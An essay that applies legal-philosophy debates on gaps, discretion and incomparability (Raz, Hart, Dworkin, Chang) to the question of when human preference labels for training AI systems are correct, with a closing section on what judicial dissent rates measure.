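The legal positivist Joseph Raz held that the law contains gaps, and *Raz on Gaps* lists three sources, including vagueness and conflicts between rules when the law provides no way to decide which prevails. In *Riggs v Palmer*, for example, the statute on wills supported Elmer's claim, but an old maxim that nobody may profit from a crime counted against it. If nothing in New York law ranked the two, the case had no right answer in law. Dworkin would reply that the best justification of the settled law does rank them.

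Guidelines for raters can easily contain conflicting instructions. A developer might ask raters to prefer the more complete answer and also the shorter one. Unless the developer ranks the two instructions, the guidelines favor neither a thorough answer nor a brief one.

Raz's third source of gaps is any law that appeals to moral considerations. *Raz on Gaps* treats this as the surprising part of his theory. English law can invalidate immoral contracts in various ways, so on his theory judges would seem to have discretion over every contract, yet English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding. Even if Raz is right, such a gap may exist only in the law, and morality might still require one answer. Similarly, when raters have to choose "the more respectful answer", the guidelines may not settle the choice, but something outside them might.

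Raz did not think that a mere absence of law creates a gap. If one person claims a service from another and no law gives a right to it, the claim fails. He relied on the closure rule that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) sets out the reasoning. Let R(p) mean that there is a conclusive legal reason to do p. If R(p) is false, then by definition the law permits people not to do p. So the law always either requires p or permits people to omit it.

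Navarro objects that a definition cannot decide a dispute. "Permitted" here means only that there is no conclusive reason to do otherwise, so if R(p) and R(not p) are both false, calling both actions permitted only restates that the law doesn't regulate them. Judges may have a duty to dismiss claims without a legal basis, but that duty would need a separate source, such as a statute. Courts usually dismiss such claims, so Raz's result is probably right in practice even if the closure rule doesn't prove it.

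In a lawsuit, the claimant loses by default if the law offers no support. Preference pairs have no such default, because neither answer is in the claimant's position. If two answers differ only in their use of headings and the guidelines don't mention headings, a rater may choose either one. Missing instructions are therefore a more serious source of indeterminacy for raters than missing law is for judges.

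### Limited discretion

Dajović explains Hart's two reasons why lawmakers cannot close every gap in a law in advance: they do not know all the facts that will arise, and so they have not fully decided what they want. A town council that banned vehicles from its park before electric scooters existed had no reason to ask whether quiet paths matter more than easy travel for people who cannot walk far, so the judge who hears the first scooter case may have to decide.

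Hart called this discretion. In a 1956 lecture at Harvard, he said that a person who exercises discretion has no rule that dictates the result, but must be able to defend the choice as wise, on a principle that deserves rational approval. Judges with discretion therefore may not simply do as they like. Hart contrasted discretion with merely choosing, as when somebody takes a martini at a party because they like martinis, and with following a clear rule, as when somebody stands for the national anthem.

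*Hart on Judicial Discretion* discusses a military example that Dworkin used to distinguish weak from strong discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, because he must use judgment to apply a standard. If he is ordered to take any five men he chooses, he has strong discretion, though others can still criticize him for choosing unfairly or foolishly.

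An indeterminate question can still have wrong answers, because a standard can exclude most answers and leave two. It would be wrong to tell the farmer that an emoji can never help to form a contract, or that the Saskatchewan ruling binds courts in every province. If the law excludes 18 of 20 possible answers and leaves only A and B, a rater who prefers one of those 18 to A makes an error, even though a rater who prefers B to A does not.

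### Neither better nor equal

Some choices are hard because the options are good in different ways. Endicott takes an example from Raz. A teaching job has shorter hours, and a job as a lawyer pays more. After careful thought, somebody concludes that neither job is better. It is tempting to infer that they are equally good, but there is a simple test of that, the small-improvement test:

1. Raise the teacher's pay slightly. The improved teaching job is better than the original one.
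2. If the original teaching job and the law job were equally good, the improved teaching job would also be better than the law job.
3. If it is not better, the original jobs were not equally good.

Two options are usually called incomparable if neither is better and they are not equal. Each may still be comparable with other options. If a teaching job and a law job are incomparable, a job with lower pay and longer hours can still be worse than both, and a large enough raise would make the teaching job better. Endicott contrasts this with offering a mother money for her child. Raising the offer does not bring the options any closer together, and keeping the child remains the better choice.

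The same thing could happen when a judge must decide custody by the child's best interests. One parent offers a more stable home, and the other has more time for the child. The second parent then moves ten minutes closer to the school. If the judge still cannot say that the second parent has the stronger claim, the two claims were not equal before the move.

Incomparability is a problem for Dworkin's argument that ties are rare, because options can be incomparable without being exactly balanced, and small additional considerations do not make them comparable. Dworkin allowed for this when he wrote that any remaining cases without right answers might come from "incommensurability in moral theory". But Endicott counts him among those who believe options can generally be measured on a common scale of value.

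Suppose an AI gives the farmer two replies, a thorough one and a plain one with a typo, and lawyers split evenly between them. The developer corrects the typo, and 95 percent of lawyers prefer the corrected version. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correction raises the plain reply's score by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points. Because the even vote gave the original two replies equal scores, the model predicts that 95 percent of lawyers will also prefer the corrected plain reply to the thorough one. That is hard to believe, because a lawyer who values thoroughness is unlikely to change sides over a typo. The vote would probably stay close to even.

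A result like that would show that the votes do not fit a single scale of scores under the Bradley-Terry rule, but it would not prove that the two replies are incomparable. Raters may find it easier to compare two nearly identical replies than two very different ones, so a small but real advantage shows up clearly when the replies are nearly identical and is hidden by other differences when they are not.

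In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement test but denies that options which pass it must be incomparable. She says they may be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. One of her examples compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly be more creative than Michelangelo. Chang then imagines a very bad sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. The sculptor improves in tiny steps until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

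The argument for parity is weakest in its claim about tiny steps, which looks very much like the claim that one hair cannot make the difference between bald and not bald. If parity exists, though, it gives a developer some extra information, because a reply on a par with an excellent one is presumably very good itself, while a reply merely incomparable with an excellent one could be much harder to rate.

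### No answer, or an answer that nobody can know

Some philosophers think that a vague word never leaves a question without a right answer. On the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson has defended, one of the million concerts is the quietest rave, but nobody can find out which. Philosophers call a question metaphysically indeterminate if it has no answer, and epistemically indeterminate if it has an answer that nobody can know. Only metaphysical indeterminacy counts as indeterminacy in a governing standard, because in the epistemic case the standard does require one answer, even though people don't know it.

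Endicott sets out one of Williamson's arguments. Let p be "this concert is a rave", and suppose that neither p nor its denial is true:

1. It is not the case that either "p" or "not p" is true.
2. A statement is true exactly when things are as it describes, so "p" is true exactly when p, and "not p" is true exactly when not p.
3. From 1 and 2, it is not the case that either p or not p.
4. So not p, and also not not p, which is a contradiction.

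Endicott replies that a believer in indeterminacy doesn't need the first line. He points out that there was no last moment when Apollo 11 was in the Earth's atmosphere, but it did not pass through a region that was neither inside the atmosphere nor outside it. Similarly, the meaning of "rave" may not determine whether a concert is one, but that doesn't put the concert in a third category. This reply avoids the contradiction but doesn't refute the epistemic theory. Endicott's case against that theory depends on a different account of meaning, in which a vague word applies to anything sufficiently similar to its standard examples and nothing sets an exact limit.

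Suppose that doctors compare two answers that recommend different drugs for a rare disease, and nobody has run a trial. One drug may well be better, so the pair could have a right answer that the doctors cannot know. A later trial might reveal it and give the developer reason to change the label, whereas no trial could establish whether roller skates are vehicles. Until there is a trial, an answer admitting that nobody knows which drug works better would be preferable to either of the two.

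### Easy cases that divide judges

Judges can agree about a difficult case. A tax dispute may take weeks of calculation, and every competent judge may still reach the same result. Judges can also disagree about a case that each of them finds easy, as Justices Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens did in *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986). A Michigan school board had agreed to protect minority teachers when it cut jobs, and had laid off white teachers with more seniority. Powell wrote the US Supreme Court's main opinion against the board, and Stevens dissented.

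Vagueness does not explain this very well, because someone unsure whether roller skates are vehicles usually hesitates, and neither justice did. Dworkin offers a better explanation by distinguishing, as Endicott reports, vague words from concepts, such as fairness, that people understand through competing theories. Disputes about those concepts often concern cases that each side considers clear. Powell objected to making individual teachers bear the burden of remedying discrimination in society at large, while Stevens emphasized the benefits of an integrated faculty for students. Each could reach a confident conclusion from his own understanding of equality.

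Endicott replies that concepts like fairness are vague as well. Keeping a prisoner in solitary confinement for 24 hours a day is cruel, and shortening the time by one minute does not seem to change that, so the sorites paradox applies to "cruel" as it does to "bald". This shows that such concepts have borderline cases, but not that *Wygant* was one or that neither justice was right. The argument from controversy would imply that *Wygant* had no right answer, but that argument has its own problems.

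Developers sometimes ask raters how confident they are or record how long they take. Those measures may identify pairs that individual raters find difficult, but they would miss a pair like *Wygant*, on which two experts quickly and confidently choose different answers. A developer can discover that disagreement only by showing the pair to more than one expert.

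## What would make a preference label correct

When two experts confidently choose different answers, one of them must be wrong only if there is something the label should have matched. Developers rarely state what that is. Coyne describes three jobs that raters might be doing: extending the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising authority, where their decision counts because of who they are.

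Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An AI system might try to be accurate, refer the user to an expert or reduce the user's anxiety, and these aims favor different replies. Suppose answer A lists possible causes, including depression, diabetes and, rarely, a brain tumor, and advises seeing a doctor. Answer B says the cause is usually minor and suggests two weeks of regular sleep before seeing anyone. A developer shows both answers to ten doctors, and six choose A.

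### One medical pair, three standards

If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgments, the correct label is the one the designers would have given. If the designers want the system to mention every serious cause, the four doctors who chose B made an error, even if they know far more medicine than the designers do. Disagreement suggests that somebody has misunderstood what the designers want. A developer should therefore pick raters who tend to judge as the designers would, and test them against labels the designers wrote. Coyne finds this approach in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2022 system. The OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

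If the raters supply evidence, the correct label depends on a fact, and the developer has to specify which one. The fact might be which answer leads more people with these symptoms to a timely diagnosis. A large enough trial could settle that, and it could show that the six doctors were wrong. Disagreement is a warning sign, but it is expected because doctors often have to judge from incomplete evidence. The developer should choose raters for their knowledge, and their agreement is a reasonable but fallible check. Testing them against the designers' labels would make little sense unless the designers knew more medicine. Coyne puts questions about correct drug doses in this category.

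The fact might instead concern people's preferences, such as which answer most patients would rather receive. A representative group of patients would then be more useful than ten doctors. If the patients split 60-40, the split is itself the fact the developer wanted to learn. A patient can hardly be mistaken about which answer they prefer, but a doctor can guess wrong about what most patients prefer.

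If the raters have authority, their choice settles the matter. A rater who prefers B isn't making a mistake, as long as the choice is within the limits of what raters may decide. For example, raters with authority over what counts as "harmful" must still apply a reasonable view of harm. Disagreement is as normal as it is in a legislature, and removing raters for disagreeing with the designers or with each other would be self-defeating. Coyne thinks raters get this authority only if they represent the wider population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, so the ten doctors would not qualify.

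These jobs can overlap. Designers may want whatever is medically true, and raters applying that wish have to look for the medical facts. A jury's verdict may deserve respect both because jurors tend to find the truth and because they were selected fairly. But a developer cannot choose raters because they agree with its staff and then present their votes as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this would let a company appear to share responsibility for its system while keeping nearly all the control.

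Raters usually have to guess which job they are doing. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the standards of company policy, the rater or the community. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters agree so little, though he does not test this. For example, ten doctors could all agree that A is medically safer and that most patients would like B better, but six might choose A for its safety while the other four choose B because patients would prefer it.

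Coyne sensibly advises developers to choose a model by asking what kind of standard governs the question. But Dworkin and Hart disagreed about what kind of standard governs hard legal questions. On Dworkin's view, lawyers' judgments about whether an emoji is a signature are evidence of an answer that the law already contains. On Hart's view, the law may leave the point open, in which case those judgments cannot be evidence of a legal answer.

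### How far Dworkin's argument carries over

Dworkin's argument relies on several features of a lawsuit. The judge applies a dispositive concept, such as validity, which fixes what the judge must do. The judge can draw on a large body of settled law and has a duty to decide the case. Questions put to raters have these features to very different degrees.

| Question | Dispositive? | Settled material | Duty to decide |
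|---|---|---|---|
| In court: is the thumbs-up a signature? | Yes | Statutes and past decisions | Yes |
| For a rater: does this answer state the statute correctly? | Nearly | The statute and the decisions on it | Only if the developer imposes one |
| For a rater: which answer is better? | No | Whatever the guideline contains | Only if the developer imposes one |

"Better" is not a dispositive concept. Two answers can be equally good, on a par or impossible to compare, and nobody's rights depend on ruling those possibilities out. If a rater has to click on A or B, that is only because of how the interface was designed. The developer could add a "no preference" button, leave the pair out of the data, or train the reward model to give both answers the same score. A court, by contrast, has to decide whether Achter owes damages.

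The lack of settled material is probably the more serious problem. Dworkin accepted that ties could easily occur in a young legal system with few rules, and many rating guidelines are less detailed than any legal system. Coyne cites a 2022 project at Anthropic whose researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. One theory of those words is that users are entitled to know what might be wrong with them, which favors A. Another is that a system should not frighten people over unlikely diseases, which favors B. Both theories fit the guideline perfectly because it has so little content.

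Dworkin could reply that fit is only half of his test, and that one of these theories must still be morally better. Perhaps patients do have a right to know. In that case, morality, not the guideline, would determine the correct label, and the raters would be supplying evidence about a moral fact. A developer who wants such evidence should ask raters for it directly and should not assume that medical training is enough to qualify them.

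The argument applies much better to questions about what the law is, because raters can check an answer against statutes and past decisions. But experts can still disagree even when they have plenty of legal material to consult. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two annotators trained in French civil law judged whether passages in court decisions implicitly applied particular articles of law. They agreed on only 66.6 percent of 1,015 items, with a kappa of 0.33. One said yes to 67 percent of the items and the other to 50 percent, which implies that about three quarters of their disagreements ran in the same direction. This seems to reflect different ideas of what "implicitly" requires more than scattered mistakes.

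The emoji pair raises both kinds of question. Dworkin's argument applies in full to whether the law treats a thumbs-up as a signature, but not to which reply is better for the farmer. Even if the law does require A's conclusion, a reply that mentioned the dissent and warned that another court might disagree could serve the farmer better. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own standard, so that a lawyer would rate legal accuracy apart from tone or usefulness. He accepts that the developer still has to decide how much each quality counts, and that this decision also needs a standard.

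### How much the principles leave open

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how often a set of written principles determines which answer is better. They call the freedom that raters have "alignment discretion", and they sort pairs by asking which answer each principle favors:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one answer and some favor the other.
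- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

The tiredness pair is a case of conflict, since accuracy favors A and reducing anxiety favors B.

Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets of human preferences about safety, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project in which members of the public proposed rules for a chatbot, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20 percent of pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles, the human label went against it 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call such labels arbitrary.

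That word seems too strong. The raters were never told to follow these 21 principles, so going against them broke no standard the raters had agreed to apply. A "consensus" may also consist of one principle that favors an answer and 20 that favor neither. And because GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favored, the figure partly measures disagreement with GPT-4o. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, which they acknowledge is to be expected.

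Buyl and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry rule to weight each principle by how often the labels matched it when it conflicted with another principle. In HH-RLHF, the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the most weight, and those of being helpful and protecting free speech had little, but no principle matched the labels in every conflict. Two reward models trained on these labels learned a similar ranking, with 14 and 21 percent of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the labels. A Llama language model then trained with a reward model had 71 percent in the opposite order, compared with 69 percent before that training. So the final system may weigh principles incorrectly even if the raters weigh them correctly.

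Buyl and colleagues treat a conflict between principles as a place where the rater has to use discretion, which is close to Hart's view. Dworkin thought that principles have weight, and that a judge who finds two of them opposed can still be wrong about which is weightier. On his view, the 15 to 20 percent measures how often the principles on this list have to be weighed against each other, not how often a pair of responses has no right answer.

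### Building up answers from decided cases

A developer can make a thin guideline more specific by deciding cases. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, takes this idea from Hart's account of precedent. A judge who has to decide whether roller skates are vehicles may have little guidance, but the next judge, who has to decide about skateboards, can compare them with roller skates. As decisions accumulate, the rule covers more cases and becomes easier to apply predictably. Similarly, if the developer rules that A is the better reply to the tired user, raters can use that ruling when another user complains of headaches.

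Caputo adds the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. One doctor might choose A because patients have a right to know, and another because it gets sick people to a doctor sooner. The developer can adopt their shared answer without choosing between their theories. But their agreement on A doesn't settle cases where the two reasons support different answers. If the next user asks not to hear about frightening possibilities, the doctor who cares about a patient's right to know might respect that wish, while the other might still want to stress the danger so that the user makes an appointment.

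Caputo proposes that, for rules written by the public, an AI system generate examples of each rule in use and participants mark the ones that match what they meant. He has not tested the method and expects difficulties. A language model may produce mostly standard examples, but the participants need borderline ones. Somebody would also have to decide how much weight an earlier ruling carries, which is disputed in law.

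### Whether clearer rules reduce disagreement

AI companies now publish long documents on how their systems should behave, and these could supply some of the settled material that rating guidelines lack. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested the OpenAI Model Spec as it then stood. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by half. Three AI models judged whether 5,000 replies from OpenAI's systems complied with the Spec. Any two of the judges agreed on 68 to 77 percent of replies, and kappa for all three was 0.42.

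The researchers checked disagreements by hand and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge thought the reply met the requirement of factual accuracy because everything in it was true, while another thought it violated that requirement by leaving out two established theories. Because the requests were deliberately difficult, these figures do not measure how often such problems arise in ordinary conversations.

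Zhang and colleagues also found very different replies that all complied with the Spec. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The Spec ruled out the worst answers but didn't rank the acceptable ones, and preference pairs often consist of two acceptable answers.

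A document also leaves a gap when it lists principles without a rule for combining them. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had AI models infer lists of principles from preference data, then applied each list in two ways. A language model either read the whole list and chose an answer, or judged each principle separately and went with the majority. The two methods chose the same answer only 73 percent of the time. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised agreement to 78 percent, but did not supply the missing ranking.

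Researchers have had more success with single rules. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. They had five other AI models judge whether chatbot replies complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the rest on more than half of the replies. The researchers then borrowed two remedies from law.

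One method was to tell every judge how to read the rule, for instance strictly by its words or broadly by its purpose. Entropy, the measure of disagreement, is 0 if all judges agree and 1 if they are evenly split. The most effective instruction reduced average entropy for a rule about equality from 0.81 to 0.55, but some instructions made no difference for other rules.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version said they "must not promote or condone" them. When one AI judge applied the rule using twelve methods of interpretation, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. This is probably because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A soup recipe, for example, plainly satisfies the new rule, but it is unclear whether it satisfies the old one, because it does nothing to oppose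 torture. The new rule also seems to demand less, since a neutral reply to somebody who praises torture might now comply. Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a rewritten rule still matches what its author intended.

Very detailed rules can nearly eliminate disagreement between AI judges. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, describe how Cisco defines categories of harmful content. Its definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long. When AI models disagree about a conversation, another model drafts an amendment to the definition, and a person decides whether to accept it. The long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph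 definitions.

People benefited less than AI models from the full definition of non-violent crime. With it, three human raters disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. Berlin and Swanda found that people often put a conversation in a neighboring category, or reacted to alarming words without working through the definition. These were errors, because the definition did contain an answer. They suggest a limit to how much detail a developer can usefully give human experts. The gap between people and models was much smaller for harassment and hate speech.

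But more agreement is not always progress. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had an AI editor rewrite the parts of a rating guide on which five AI judges disagreed most. The editor never saw human ratings. For a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha. The same number of edits to other parts of the guide barely raised it, so targeting the disputed parts mattered. Yet the judges' ratings came no closer to those of human experts who had rated the same summaries. For a set of medical conversations, the edits did not detectably improve agreement among the judges or with physicians. The human ratings may have had faults, but the summary results show that judges can converge on a reading of the rules that the experts do not share.

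Rules can also fail in two ways that call for different repairs. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask each rater whether a rule permits a particular case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. They turn the two replies into a number x, which is 1 for "permitted", 0 for "prohibited" and 0.5 if the rater says neither or both. If m is the average of x across raters, the ambiguity of the rule in that case is

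4m(1 − m) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x.

The first term on the right measures how undecided individual raters are, and the second measures how far raters differ from one another. If ten raters all answer 0.5, ambiguity is at its maximum of 1 and comes entirely from indecision. If five are sure the rule permits the case and five are sure it prohibits it, ambiguity is again 1 but comes entirely from differences between raters. In the first case the developer probably needs to add a provision, and in the second somebody has to choose between two readings. A rater who misread the rule would also increase the second term, so the measure does not separate ambiguity from error.

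Ambiguity can also be useful. Dong and colleagues note that it can let a law adapt to technology its drafters did not foresee. Similarly, a developer who specifies every detail of medical advice today may have to revise some of it when medical practice changes.

### Finding an answer or making one

Suppose the developer now adds a sentence to the guideline: "Always mention serious causes, however rare." All ten doctors choose A the next time they see the tiredness pair. That label may have been correct all along, or the new sentence may have made it correct.

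If the designers had always wanted serious causes mentioned but failed to write it down, the correct answer existed before the amendment. In that case, under the extension model, the four doctors who chose B made an error, though an excusable one. If the designers had never thought about the matter, the amendment created the answer, and the four doctors made no error because there was no answer yet for their choice to conflict with. Hart thought that legislators are often in this second position.

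A developer can investigate this more easily than a court can, because the designers are usually available. OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, according to Coyne. But a designer who replies in a chat room may be making up a policy on the spot. Asking several designers separately, before they discuss the case, would reveal more. If they all give the same answer, they probably already shared a view. Otherwise, the amendment is probably a new decision.

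Amending the guideline cannot change the facts about medicine or law. If the guideline lists an unsafe dose as safe, raters who follow it will agree, and their labels will correctly extend the designers' judgment but be wrong about the drug. Likewise, if a developer told all ten contract lawyers to treat a thumbs-up as a signature, their vote on the emoji pair would become unanimous, but the farmer's chances in court would stay the same.

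When an amendment creates an answer, earlier labels become outdated, even though they were not mistakes. The developer needs to record which version of the guideline each rater used and collect new labels for the pairs affected by the change. Otherwise, the training data will mix old votes for B with new votes for A, and the reward model will learn from a split between raters who followed different rules.

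## What judges' dissent rates measure

Many judges say that only about one in ten of their cases is hard, and dissent rates seem to support them. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, found dissents in only 2.6 percent of cases in the US courts of appeals, the federal courts one level below the Supreme Court. If judges disagree whenever a case is hard, and dissent whenever they disagree, nearly all of these cases have clear answers. By the same reasoning, most Supreme Court cases lack clear answers, because at least one justice dissented in 62 percent of them.

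Dissent rates are weak evidence of how often legal questions lack a correct answer. Judges who disagree often don't dissent, and judges can split over a question with a clear answer if one of them makes a mistake. The rates also depend heavily on which cases a researcher counts.

### Counting cases

Epstein and colleagues got 2.6 percent by dividing about 13,000 dissents from 1990 to 2007 by all the cases the courts decided on the merits, roughly half a million. Those cases include many without a published opinion, and some that ended because the parties settled or gave up. In a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, the researchers found 80 with a dissent, or 7.8 percent.

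The choice of denominator alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases and publishes opinions in 300 of them, 24 with a dissent. Its dissent rate is 8 percent of published opinions but 2.4 percent of all cases. In most of these courts, lawyers could not cite an unpublished decision as a precedent, so judges rarely bothered to record a dissent from one. Including unpublished decisions therefore adds many cases but hardly any dissents, even if the judges disagreed. But published cases are usually harder, so 7.8 percent is probably too high an estimate for all the courts' cases.

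The Supreme Court's rate also depends on how it is counted. The 62 percent figure covers all cases from 1952 to 2008, while the rate was 58.8 percent in a sample of 446 opinions from three of the Court's annual terms. In a later essay, *Are Even Unanimous Decisions in the United States Supreme Court Ideological?* (2012), the same three researchers found that about 30 percent of argued cases from 1946 to 2009 were unanimous, which implies a dissent rate of about 70 percent. They left out unanimous cases in which a justice was absent, because the missing justice might have dissented.

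These rates exclude concurrences, which are separate opinions by judges who accept the outcome but often not the reasoning. Justices who all vote for the same party may still disagree about what the law is. In the 2012 data, 41 percent of unanimous Supreme Court decisions had at least one concurrence.

### Three judges or nine

Appeals courts normally sit in panels of three, and the Supreme Court has nine justices, which leaves more room for disagreement. Epstein and colleagues estimate how much this matters by supposing that each judge independently favors the party appealing with probability p. If n is the number of judges and d is the chance that a disagreement leads to a dissent, then

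P(dissent) = d[1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ].

The term pⁿ is the chance that all n judges favor one side, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all favor the other. If p = 0.7 and disagreement always leads to a dissent, a panel of three will have a dissent in 63 percent of cases and a court of nine in 96 percent.

They calculate that size alone could roughly double the dissent rate. The Supreme Court's rate is at least seven times the appeals courts' rate for published opinions, so they conclude that appeals judges are more reluctant to dissent. Their formula probably understates the effect of size, because in it a divided court has the same chance of a dissent however many judges are in the minority. If each judge in the minority instead had an independent 25 percent chance of dissenting, the rates for p = 0.7 would be 16 percent for three judges and 49 percent for nine, a threefold difference that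 is still well short of the sevenfold one.

To compare judges with raters, it is more useful to know how often two judges disagree than how often a case has a dissent. When a panel of three splits 2–1, as the Saskatchewan court did over the emoji, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree. A dissent rate of 7.8 percent therefore means that two members of the same panel openly disagree in 5.2 percent of cases. On a court of nine, 8 of the 36 pairs disagree in an 8–1 split, and 20 disagree in a 5–4 split. With the Supreme Court's dissent rate of 62 percent, two justices could openly disagree in anywhere from 14 to 34 percent of cases.

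### The cost of dissenting

A judge who disagrees with the majority may decide that dissenting is not worth the trouble, which Epstein and colleagues call dissent aversion. Writing a dissent takes effort. It also makes work for the majority's author, who often revises the opinion to answer it, and colleagues may resent the extra work. A dissent might influence later cases or improve the judge's reputation, but the researchers think these benefits are usually small.

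They found some evidence for each part of this account. Majority opinions in the appeals courts averaged 4,733 words when there was a dissent and 3,354 when there was not. The difference hardly changed after they adjusted for caseload, subject and whether the court reversed the lower court's decision, although difficult cases may still produce both long opinions and dissents. Later decisions in the same circuit, the court's regional division, never cited 72 of the 80 dissents in their sample. Dissenting may do more to attract the Supreme Court's attention. The Court agreed to hear 9.0 percent of the cases it was asked to review if a judge had dissented in the appeals court, compared with 1.7 percent otherwise, but the researchers did not adjust these figures for the importance of the case.

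They illustrate the effect of dissent aversion with an imaginary court of five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven appointed by Democratic presidents. Judges from different groups disagree in 40 percent of cases. A judge dissents only when sitting with two judges from the other group, and then in only a quarter of the cases where they disagree.

1. A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in 38 percent of cases and dissents in a tenth of those, or 3.8 percent of the total.
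2. A Democratic appointee sits with two Republican appointees in 18 percent of cases and dissents in 1.8 percent of the total.
3. Averaged over all twelve judges, about 2.6 percent of votes are dissents.
4. Each case has three votes, so about 7.8 percent of cases have a dissent.

The judges on this court disagree in nearly a third of cases but dissent in only 7.8 percent, about a quarter as many. That dissent rate matches the real rate for published opinions, but so would the rate of a court whose judges disagreed in only 7.8 percent of cases and always dissented. The match therefore does not show that real judges suppress three out of four disagreements.

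To test their account, Epstein and colleagues compared dissent rates across the twelve regional circuits from 1990 to 2006. A circuit with 10 percent more judges had a dissent rate about 6.5 percent higher. They expected this because judges who sit together less often have less reason to keep each other happy. A circuit with a 10 percent higher caseload per judge had a dissent rate about 7 percent lower. Circuits whose judges had a wider range of political views had more dissents. Over roughly the same period, the average dissent rate fell from about 3.4 to 2.4 percent as the number of cases per active judge rose from 155 to 205.

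The caseload result may have a simpler explanation than dissent aversion. The dissent rate is dissents divided by cases, so if the extra cases were mostly routine, the rate would fall even if the number of dissents stayed the same. The evidence on circuit size is also mixed. When Congress divided the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s, its number of judges fell from 25 to 13 and its average dissent rate fell from 3.6 percent to 1.7 percent. But ten of the 25 judges had arrived only in 1980, so for most of the earlier period the court had been nearly as small as it was after the split. The researchers found that rising caseload accounted for the drop and that the number of judges had no significant effect.

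Changes in Supreme Court votes are more direct evidence of hidden disagreement. The justices first vote at a private conference and can switch sides before the Court publishes its decision. Epstein and colleagues report a study by the political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, who found that at least one justice switched in 36.6 percent of cases in the 1969 to 1985 terms. Most who switched joined the majority. Justice Byron White switched in 22.5 percent of the cases in which he first voted with the minority, but in only 3.3 percent of those in which he first voted with the majority. A good draft opinion may have persuaded some of these justices, but the published votes still leave out disagreements that existed at the conference.

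Epstein and colleagues argue in their 2012 essay that even a slight reluctance to dissent can make a decision unanimous if the justices care little about the outcome. They found that only 20 percent of decisions on free speech and criminal procedure were unanimous, compared with 41 percent of those on the powers of the courts. They also found that the Court's political leanings had some effect on unanimous decisions. This suggests that unanimity doesn't come only from clear law, but the Court's choice of cases could also explain the effect. A conservative Court might choose to review more of the liberal rulings that lower courts got plainly wrong, and a liberal Court more of the conservative ones.

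Raters usually work alone and don't risk annoying colleagues by disagreeing, so their votes resemble the justices' first votes more than the published ones. But raters can have other reasons to conform. If a developer screens raters for agreement with its own staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a rater who knows this has a reason to guess what the staff want. If a developer asks raters to discuss a pair and submit one agreed answer, some may give way to finish the task.

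### Dissenting for an audience

Some judges benefit from separate opinions in ways that citation counts don't measure. For *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, Larsen and Devins (2026) interviewed more than 25 federal appeals judges, including at least one from every circuit. They report that separate opinions are becoming more common, probably in part because presidents have been appointing more polarized judges. Some judges now seem to write for a national audience, perhaps to promote a cause or to improve their chances of a Supreme Court seat. One judge released his dissent in a gun case with an 18-minute video in which he took firearms apart in his chambers.

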